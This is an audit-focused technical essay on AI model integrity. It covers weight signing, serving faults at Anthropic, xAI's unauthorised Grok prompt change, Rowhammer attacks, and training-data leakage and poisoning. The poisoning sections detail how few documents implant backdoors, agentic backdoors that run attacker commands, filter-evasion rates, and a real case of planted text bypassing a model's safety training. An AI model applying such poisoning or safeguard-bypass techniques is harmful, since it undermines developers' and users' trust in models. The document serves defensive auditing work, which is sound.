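| Signature | A holder of the key vouched for exactly these files. | Whether that person had the authority to approve them |
| Log of signings | The signing left a record. | Whether anyone looks at the record |
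| Check at loading | The server read the signed files when it started. | Later changes in memory, and everything besides the files |
| Attestation | A genuine chip ran the expected software. | Mistakes in that software, and flaws in the chip |

Attestation adds fairly little overhead where it is available. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protected mode on NVIDIA's Hopper chips slows most language-model queries by less than 7%. However, attestation moves trust to the chip's maker, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that schemes built on particular confidential-computing GPUs don't carry over to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves Claude on TPUs and Trainium as well as NVIDIA chips.

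### The same weights, different answers

In April 2024, customers complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment preserved by Willison (2024), that the model file "never changes and is immutable once loaded" and that he couldn't see anywhere drift could happen. Sixteen months later, three faults at Anthropic revealed places where drift could happen.

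Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the earliest issue to August 5, 2025, when the service began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer conversations. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and about 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

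On August 25 a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips made the software give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got obvious errors in code.

New code released at about the same time exposed a fault in the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, parts of the software identified different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes excluded the most probable token. Engineers removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the same step.

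Nothing in this account suggests that anyone altered a weights file, so a check of stored hashes would presumably have passed throughout August. A check that each change was approved might also have passed, because engineers made the changes deliberately, as part of their jobs, and didn't foresee the effects. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown the problem.

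A similar thing happened in 2026, one layer further from the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes that made answers worse but did not affect the API, the interface that other companies' programs use. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and told users. Later that month a bug made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. In April the company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but engineers removed it after one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

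The lower default is hard to call an integrity failure, since the company had the authority to change it and disclosed the change. The other two are closer to the accidental alterations that some definitions count as integrity failures. All three show why an approved configuration has to list not only the weights but also the system prompt, default settings, number format, routing rules, compiler version and chip type.

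### An unauthorised prompt

xAI's case is simpler because the company itself called the change unauthorised. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. Nobody needed to retrain the model or open the weights file. A few sentences of text were enough.

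xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and the person who made the change got round it. The company didn't disclose who that was, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. After two such incidents in about three months, an auditor would doubt the design of the control as well as people's compliance with it. If an employee can put a prompt into service without a reviewer's approval, the review is only a custom. A technical fix would be to have the server reject any prompt without a reviewer's signature, just as it would reject unsigned weights.

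xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. Publication lets outsiders notice an odd instruction, but they can't tell from the published text whether it matches the prompt in use.

### Bits that flip in memory

Even if the files, prompts and settings are correct, the copy of the weights in a chip's memory can change. Rowhammer is an attack in which a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

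One bit can do so much damage because it can change a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format the researchers attacked, five bits hold the exponent, and flipping the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical small weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.0132 becomes about 865, which swamps the other numbers in its part of the calculation.

These results required error correction to be off. Error correction stores extra bits with the data so the chip can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more flips and also got past this protection. With error correction on, the A6000 had an error it could detect but not repair about once an hour on average, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. Three flips in one block can be worse, because the chip may "correct" the data to a wrong value and continue without warning.

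The attacker has to run code on the same GPU as the victim, so a frontier developer that shares its chips with nobody is much less exposed. The experiments also used workstation cards, whose memory differs from that of large data-centre chips such as the H100. A developer with unshared chips still can't rule out silent data corruption from a defective chip, because error correction doesn't cover every circuit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) points out that even rare silent corruption matters across a large cluster. Reloading the weights from a clean copy repairs a flipped bit but not a defective circuit.

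### Whose authority counts

An auditor testing for unauthorised changes needs to know who is authorised to make changes. For Grok's prompt, that was obviously xAI, but the question is much harder to answer when a customer distrusts the developer.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that nobody would use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith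 Freehills Kramer.

Signing schemes normally treat the developer as the authority and everyone else as a possible attacker. In the government's argument, the developer is itself a possible attacker. Even if an update had passed all of Anthropic's approvals and had a valid signature, the Pentagon could still consider it a change by the wrong party.

Anthropic had asked for limits on two uses, which is different from tampering with a model in service. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, whatever the technical risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November. The California ruling doesn't cancel it, because the two rulings concern different laws.

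The majority's concern is technically sound, because a company that can update a model can also alter it. But this is true of every developer that serves its own model, so it doesn't set Anthropic apart from OpenAI or Google. Countersigning would reduce the risk with any of them. The customer would also sign each release, and the servers would reject weights without both signatures, so the developer couldn't replace the model without the customer's knowledge. Countersigning wouldn't address unwanted behaviour already in the model when the customer approved it. An auditor's criteria should therefore state who may approve each kind of change, and for which customers.

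### Testing the files and the changes

The auditor can test file integrity directly by recomputing the hashes on a sample of live servers and comparing them with the signed manifest. The sample should include every type of chip and every cloud company used to serve the model. The auditor should hash the weights in working memory as well as on disk on some of the servers.

The hash of the weights in service may differ from the approved hash even if nobody has tampered with them. Engineers split the weights across many chips and sometimes convert them to a shorter number format, and either step changes the hash. The developer needs an approved hash for each converted version. The auditor can repeat one conversion from the approved original and check whether the result matches the version in service. Without this test, someone could alter the weights during conversion and sign the altered version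 without being noticed.

The auditor can trace a sample of changes from request to approval to release and check that the tests came before the release. The population sampled should include changes to prompts, routing rules, default settings and compiler versions. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, so an auditor could pick 25 of those changes and ask for the results. As with access to the weights, the auditor should also start with what is live and trace it back to its approval. Comparing Grok's live prompt with the last approved one would have exposed the May change immediately.

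To test the check at loading, the auditor can try to load a harmless test file on a server that is identical to the live ones but receives no customer traffic. Four versions of the file test different things:

- one with no signature
- one that somebody altered by a single byte after signing
- one with a valid signature from an employee who has no authority to approve models
- an old model that the developer has since withdrawn

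The server should refuse all four, and somebody should receive an alert. The withdrawn model is the easiest to overlook because its signature is still valid. Unless the server also checks a list of currently approved versions, an attacker could bring back a model with a known weakness without forging anything.

### Comparing live answers with a reference copy

None of these tests would reliably have caught Anthropic's compiler fault. For that, the auditor has to compare the answers themselves with those of a reference copy, which is a trusted installation of the approved model with the approved settings. Zhou and colleagues give a definition to test against. Service integrity requires, for every request x in the customer's workload,

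D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

Here M\*(x) is the range of answers, with their probabilities, that the promised model would give, S(x) is the same for the service as it actually runs, D measures the distance between them, and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences. (They add a second condition, that the bill matches the tokens actually used.)

The allowance is necessary because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up billions of numbers. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the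 server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

So the auditor can't simply fail every answer that differs. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how surprising each difference is. The reference copy reads the original request together with the answer that the customer received. Using the random seed from the original run, it works out at each position which token it would have picked itself. The score for a position is

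δ = (highest value of ℓ + T·g among all tokens) − (value of ℓ + T·g for the token served)

where ℓ is the model's raw preference for a token, T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness the service allows, and g is a random number that the seed fixes. If the reference prefers one word at 12.31 and the service chose another at 12.30, the score is 0.01, and rounding explains it. If the service chose a Thai character at 3.10, the score is 9.21, and rounding doesn't. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from installations known to be sound.

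In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished the correct model from a version with 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes were harder to detect. When the correctly configured deployments included two types of GPU, the normal range of variation widened, and a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to detect in one of the models.

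A fault that affects few requests may also barely change the average, so the auditor should check the worst individual answers too. A random sample would have needed about 370 requests to have a 95% chance of including a misrouted one when the misrouting rate was 0.8%, but only 18 at the 16% peak. On Google's cloud platform the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so an auditor who tested only there would have needed about 750,000. The auditor should sample ordinary traffic after the answers have gone out, so that nobody can treat the auditor's requests differently. To protect customers, the comparison can run inside the developer's systems and show the auditor only the scores.

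Auditors can compare outputs exactly under tighter conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results for repeated runs with the same type of GPU, software, number format and division of work among chips. Results usually still depended on how many requests the server handled together, so the developer would have to record that number or use software that removes its effect. According to *Vosti* (2026), widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang now have modes that do this. These modes are slower, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 61.5% in an early version and about 34% in a later one.

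Matching results across different chips is harder still. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieved identical results across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but only for one kind of model layer. A developer with the resources might run a small share of its traffic in an exact mode for auditors. For a service that runs on NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips, most of the comparison will remain statistical for now.

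### Checking from outside the company

A customer usually sees only the model's text output, and a dishonest provider has a financial reason to substitute a smaller model or a less precise number format. In a mid-2024 audit that Zhou and colleagues describe, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights, though the difference alone doesn't prove dishonesty.

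Newer tests need little data but still make mistakes. *API-TAIL* (2026) audits a service with 200 requests, for less than 16 cents. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that substituted another model in a tenth of its responses. If 5 out of 100 providers did this, the test would catch three or four of them at those rates and could also flag six or seven honest ones, so a single positive result is a reason to investigate further. *AgentProv* (2026) notes that honest providers can be wrongly flagged because they add their own system prompts, which change the text. It instead examines which tools the model chooses to use, which small prompt changes rarely affect, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its experiments.

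These methods require a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and outsiders don't have one for Claude or GPT. They can compare the service's current answers with its past ones. This may reveal a change, but it can't show whether the original was the model they were promised. A signed receipt from the developer adds little if the developer is the party under suspicion. Attestation and cryptographic proofs would be better evidence, but Zhou and colleagues found none that customers could adopt without the provider's cooperation.

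Song's prototype produces a proof that an answer came from the model and configuration the provider had committed to, without revealing the weights or the hidden prompt. A willing provider might eventually offer such proofs. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time, and checking one takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The default setting guards only against gross substitution, since a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation for each proof.

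## Training data: secrecy, provenance and poisoning

A hash, signature or reference copy can show that a developer is serving the model it approved, but not what the model learned from its training data before approval. Training data also differs from most data IT auditors see, because the developer didn't write most of it, can read only a tiny part of it, and may reveal some of it in the model's answers.

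Availability is the simplest of the three requirements for training data. A publisher can let a licence lapse, a website can go offline, and a person may have a legal right to have their data deleted. The developer usually keeps its own copy of what it collects, so it mainly risks losing the ability to repeat a training run, for instance to find out why an old model misbehaves. Repeating a run requires the same documents in the same order, plus the same code, settings and random seeds, and even then rounding on the chips can make the weights slightly different. An auditor can pick a past run, ask engineers to reassemble its data from the records, and check that the hashes match.

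### How a model leaks its training data

Training data can leak from storage, where an auditor can test access to it in much the same way as access to the weights. It can also leak from the finished model if the model has memorised passages, meaning that it can reproduce them almost word for word when they are not in the prompt. Getting memorised passages out of a model by querying it is called training-data extraction.

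Membership inference attacks try only to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on letters to patients at its HIV clinic. Anyone who can establish that a neighbour's letter was in the training data learns the diagnosis, even if the model never reproduces any of it. The attacks rely on a model predicting text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't. But some text, such as a standard copyright notice, is easy to predict anyway. When a document appears only once among trillions of training tokens, published attacks have mostly done little better than guessing. They work better on the small datasets used late in training, which are often repeated several times.

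Memorisation is more likely when a passage appears many times in the data and when the model is larger. In January 2026 researchers at Stanford University reported extracting long passages of well-known books from commercial models. After bypassing the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then nearly a year old, they recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. This matters a great deal to publishers, but it is weaker evidence that private records can be extracted, because parts of the novel appear all over the internet and a private letter may appear only once.

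### Planting a secret and looking for it later

An auditor can measure memorisation with canaries, which are unique strings that someone plants in the data before training. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the usual measure, called exposure, in 2019. Suppose the auditor has a list of 32 words and draws two at random to complete the sentence "The vault password is ...". There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible sentences, and only one of them, say "maple river", goes into the training data. After training, the auditor has the model compute how probable it finds each of the 1,024 sentences and ranks them. Then

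exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

| Rank of "maple river" | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high if the model learned nothing about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 in 128 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 512 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

An exposure of 10 is strong evidence that the model memorised the password, while an exposure of 1 would often occur by chance. The auditor should plant many canaries and assess the results together. With 100 canaries, there is about a 9% chance that at least one would rank first even if the model had learned none of them.

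It also helps to plant some canaries once, some ten times and some a hundred times. If only those with a hundred copies have high exposure, removing duplicates from the data should prevent most of the leakage. The developer's engineers shouldn't know which strings the auditor chose, since they could filter them out. The auditor must also check that the strings survived the developer's data cleaning and reached the model, because a canary that never got into training will look safe.

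An auditor who arrives after training can't use the canary test. Low exposure shows that the model didn't retain strings like the canaries, but it is only indirect evidence about real records, because two random words in a stock sentence don't closely resemble a medical letter.

### The price of a guarantee

Differential privacy replaces this kind of evidence with a mathematical limit. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of models that it might produce,

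P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, so nobody can learn much about that record from the model. If ε is 2, the factor is 7.4. To achieve this, the training software caps how far any single example can move the weights and then adds random noise.

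The guarantee covers one record, so an auditor needs to know what the developer counts as a record. If each document is a record and three documents mention the same person, the privacy budgets for those documents add up. At ε = 2, the factor for that person becomes e⁶, or about 400, which is hardly any protection.

The noise also makes the model worse. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends differential privacy but notes that it reduces accuracy and requires more computation. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged the model about as useful as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. A frontier developer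 could not accept that loss in its main model and stay competitive. It could still use differential privacy for a small, sensitive dataset late in training. For the rest of the data, it could rely on removing duplicates, filtering out personal data and testing with canaries.

### An authentic page can still be poisoned

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Ordinary integrity controls work well against some forms of it. *Development-time threats*, from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, lists several places where an attacker can interfere with data, and a hash would reveal the interference in only some of them.

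| Where the bad data gets in | Would a hash reveal it? |
|---|---|
| In the developer's storage, after collection | Yes, if the developer recorded a hash at collection |
| On the way from a supplier | Yes, if the supplier signed the data before sending it |
| At the supplier, before signing | No |
| On the public web, before collection | No |

The federal definition of integrity doesn't cover the last case, because the developer's copy of the page is unaltered. The NSA uses a broader definition from the US intelligence agencies, which covers both unexpected changes and how far data can be trusted because of its "provenance, pedigree, lineage". Provenance is a record of where data came from and every step that changed it. Under this definition, an auditor can at least test whether the developer knew where a poisoned page came from and had a reason to trust it.

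Even a perfect record of where data came from doesn't establish that its content is sound. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can prove which site the report came from, but not that it is raining in New York. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good substitute for checking the data. This works less well for websites that publish text from strangers. A newspaper, for example, may check its articles carefully but hardly look at the comments underneath.

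Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in comments would end up in a training set. They took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated the comments in saved copies so as not to interfere with real sites. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
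- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of those then survived the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters Graf and colleagues used. The same method showed that planted advertisements would fail, because the software doesn't extract their text from the page. The estimate for comments may be too high, since some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show. Frontier developers also use their own filters, which may be stricter.

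At least one person seems to have poisoned a model's training data outside a laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and it ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text let users bypass the model's safety training.

### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers usually expressed poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the data, larger datasets would offer some protection, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens and few attackers could get that much text into the collection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

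The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

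The planted behaviour was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise. To measure this, the team gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

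The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked about equally well in models of every size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest.

This is probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn what follows it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. They found the same pattern later in training, when they taught an existing model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

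These results undercut the standard advice, given by OWASP in 2024, that developers add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. For backdoors of this kind, doubling the clean data had very little effect. There is more support for continuing to train on clean data after the poisoned data. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, this gradually weakened the backdoor, though at a varying rate that the team couldn't explain.

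Banerjee and Aarne read the study as suggesting that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. That may be right, but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and frontier models are far larger. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern continues. Gibberish is also easy to plant and fairly harmless, while an attacker who wants a model to write insecure code needs it to do something much more specific. The main experiments ended before post-training, when a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so they couldn't show whether the backdoor would have reached a customer.

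Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to particular documents first and the developer can later inspect both the data and the model with whatever tools exist by then. This is reasonable, but it applies only if the developer has kept the data and can trace it, and inspection is much easier when the developer already suspects something.

### What later experiments changed

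A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took up the questions about post-training and harmful behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was designed to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker when they encountered a trigger. The trigger was a rare string in one version and ordinary text that a user's request might contain in the other.

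The table gives the share of test requests on which an agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command and did as well as clean models on tests of ability, so a developer would have missed the backdoor in its usual evaluations. The top figure looks more dramatic than it is, because an agent that ran the command on only 8% of attempts would still do so at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent in service meets a trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success.

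The amount of poison was also far larger, at 0.1% of the data, or roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of requests. That was a single run with the weaker trigger, and a run with twenty times more poison scored only 0.8%, so both figures are mostly noise. Still, 250 documents is best understood as the number needed to teach an easy behaviour to a model without post-training, and nobody has established how many it would take to teach a harmful one to a frontier model.

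Larger models don't always retain poison better. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over its competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference of the raw models shifted by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but the largest kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so ordinary training can correct it, whereas a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. The two teams also used different data and different post-training, so the disagreement is unresolved.

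For broad damage to a model, the percentage matters after all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is now the share of bad data, and C and a are numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. As the share approaches zero, so does the damage. A saboteur who wants to make a frontier model generally worse therefore needs bad data in bulk, which the developer has a good chance of noticing in its ordinary tests. An auditor should worry about the percentage of bad data when the concern is quality, and about the number of bad documents when the concern is a backdoor.

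### Why reading a sample doesn't work

Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and an auditor reads a random sample. With N documents in total, k of them bad and n in the sample, the chance of drawing at least one bad document is

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nk/N)

If the auditor reads a million documents, nk/N is 0.25 and the chance of finding at least one bad document is about 22%. For a 95% chance, nk/N has to be about 3, so the auditor has to read 12 million documents. At a minute each, that is 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of work for one person. Common Crawl holds more than 250 billion pages (Sherman, 2025, *Securing data in the AI supply chain*). If 250 of them were bad, the auditor would have to read about 3 billion pages for the same 95% chance.

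These figures assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned document on sight. An auditor who would recognise only half of them needs a sample twice as large. Finding one poisoned document leaves the other 249 in the training data, but it would show the developer what to search for.

A program can read everything, so filters are a more realistic defence, but they have to be extremely good. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 documents. If a developer treated 100 as a safe number, which is optimistic, its filters would need to catch the following shares:

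| Poisoned documents that reach the filters | Share the filters must catch to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

So an attacker can often offset a good filter by planting more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters need to catch nearly all of them. A program can search for a rare string that recurs across otherwise unrelated documents, and this might well have exposed the trigger in the 250-document study. It would be much less effective against a trigger made of ordinary words.

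Sampling is more practical for human feedback and the other small datasets used in post-training. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of about 1,200 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and two people could read that many in a couple of days. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, often supply this kind of data. An auditor with limited time for reading examples should use it on these datasets.

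OWASP describes another check that suits small datasets. The developer trains several models on different random subsets of the data, runs every example through all of them, and looks for examples on which the models disagree in unusual ways. Checking an entire web collection this way would mean paying for several large training runs.

### Testing the data pipeline

Since nobody can inspect all the data, most of an audit has to test the system that collects and records it. NSA recommends an append-only ledger, which people can add to but not rewrite, so an altered item goes in as a new entry beside the original. It also recommends a digital signature on each dataset when it arrives and another from whoever makes a later change. This advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. The record-keeping parts still apply to a frontier developer, but other parts fit badly. For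 example, a company that trains on the open web can't restrict itself to authoritative sources.

**Tracing records to their source.** The auditor samples the tokens the model actually trained on, turns them back into text, and traces each sample to its raw document. The records should give the document's web address or supplier, collection date, licence, and every filter or edit since. The auditor then recomputes the raw document's hash to check it against the record and, for a public web page, looks for a copy from around the same date in an independent archive. Random sampling works well for finding poor record-keeping, which tends to affect many records, but it is very unlikely to find poison, which may be in only a few documents. If 5% of documents have no known source, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

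An auditor can also sample pages from the same site at different dates to see whether the developer notices new text. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots this way and treating pages as riskier when strangers have added to them between two crawls. They also suggest separating comments from the main text and giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account. An auditor can check whether the developer does any of this.

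To test the filters, the auditor writes harmless documents that resemble different kinds of poison, such as random characters after an unusual phrase, or false praise for a company that doesn't exist. The auditor runs them through a copy of the real pipeline, so that none can reach a model, and counts how many remain after each stage. Graf and colleagues estimated that 7.2% of ordinary comments and 5.5% of planted ones got past the filters, a difference they didn't consider significant. The filters were removing low-quality pages and had no particular effect on an attack.

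The number of test documents limits what the auditor can conclude. If a filter catches all n test documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3/n of such documents. Catching 300 out of 300 therefore supports a miss rate below 1%. To support the 99.6% catch rate in the last row of the table above, the filter would have to catch 750 out of 750. Either result applies only to poison that resembles the test documents, so someone other than the filter's designers should write them.

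The seeded items should also go through any step that rewrites text. Some developers have a model paraphrase web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left the meaning of about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

**Checking who could write to the data store.** OWASP recommends keeping external data, data preparation and the training environment in separate areas, and giving access only to people who need it. As with the weights, the auditor compares the accounts that can change data in each area with their owners' jobs. The auditor then tries to alter a marked test record in the ledger from an account with ordinary permissions. The system should refuse, and an alert should reach someone. If an administrator can overwrite both the record and its hash, the ledger is not actually append-only.

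This control is necessary because an insider with write access doesn't have to get past any web filter. But it doesn't protect against a poisoned page that the developer collected itself. Sherman, writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, likewise says that standard controls such as access controls and encryption don't adequately address poisoning.

A complete set of signed records is worth little if the model trained on something else, so the auditor compares the approved list of datasets with the log of what the training software read. If the list adds up to 14.2 trillion tokens and the log shows 14.5 trillion, the developer has to explain the other 300 billion. Developers often repeat their best data, which may account for the difference, but the records should show the repetition. The comparison is much more precise if the software logs a hash of each batch as it reads it.

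The auditor can also re-perform a small part of the training. Engineers load one checkpoint, train it on the next recorded batches, and compare the result with the next checkpoint saved in the original run. Small differences can come from rounding. A large difference means that the data, code or settings differed from the records.

An auditor can use canaries to check independently whether a developer has excluded a dataset as promised, such as customers' conversations. The auditor plants canaries in the dataset, and if they have high exposure in the finished model, the dataset or a copy of it got into training.

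### Suppliers, and the case against protecting only the weights

A developer doesn't see what happened to a supplier's data before it arrived. Sherman recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach, modeled on the checks banks make on their customers. His example is a university website that hosts public datasets. The university may have built the datasets or may only be storing them for others, and outsiders may be able to upload anything. If they can, a developer that records "the university" as the source knows very little about where the data came from.

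The NSA suggests that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. A supplier who has never checked the data can honestly sign this certificate, because it covers only known compromises. An auditor should therefore ask what checks it rests on and repeat a few of them. The same applies to a certificate for a model that the developer uses to write training examples.

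Sherman's larger complaint is that policymakers focus on one component of AI at a time, which can leave the others exposed. Seven or eight years before he wrote, policymakers in Washington mostly talked about the quantity of training data, and by 2025 they mostly talked about weights. He counts seven data components that need protection: training data, testing data, the models themselves, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software that connect models to other programs. He argues that existing security standards already contain suitable controls for most of the risks, except poisoning and backdoors.

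The usual reason for concentrating on weights is that they contain the product of all the other spending, so their theft costs the developer most. This is persuasive for confidentiality, because someone who steals a dataset must still pay for an enormous amount of computing power, and much of the data was public to begin with. For integrity, the data deserves more attention, because any flaw in it can end up in the weights before anyone signs them. A developer with excellent protection against theft could therefore still have a poisoned model.

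Testing data is easy to overlook because it should never go into the model. Developers use it to measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. If the questions leak into the training data, the model may memorise the answers and score too high. A loss of confidentiality in a small test file can therefore undermine decisions about the whole model. Some makers of public tests put a unique string in their files to make such leaks detectable. An auditor can search the training data for that string and for the test questions, and check how readily the finished model completes the string.

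## Behavioural integrity: when the file is right and the model is wrong

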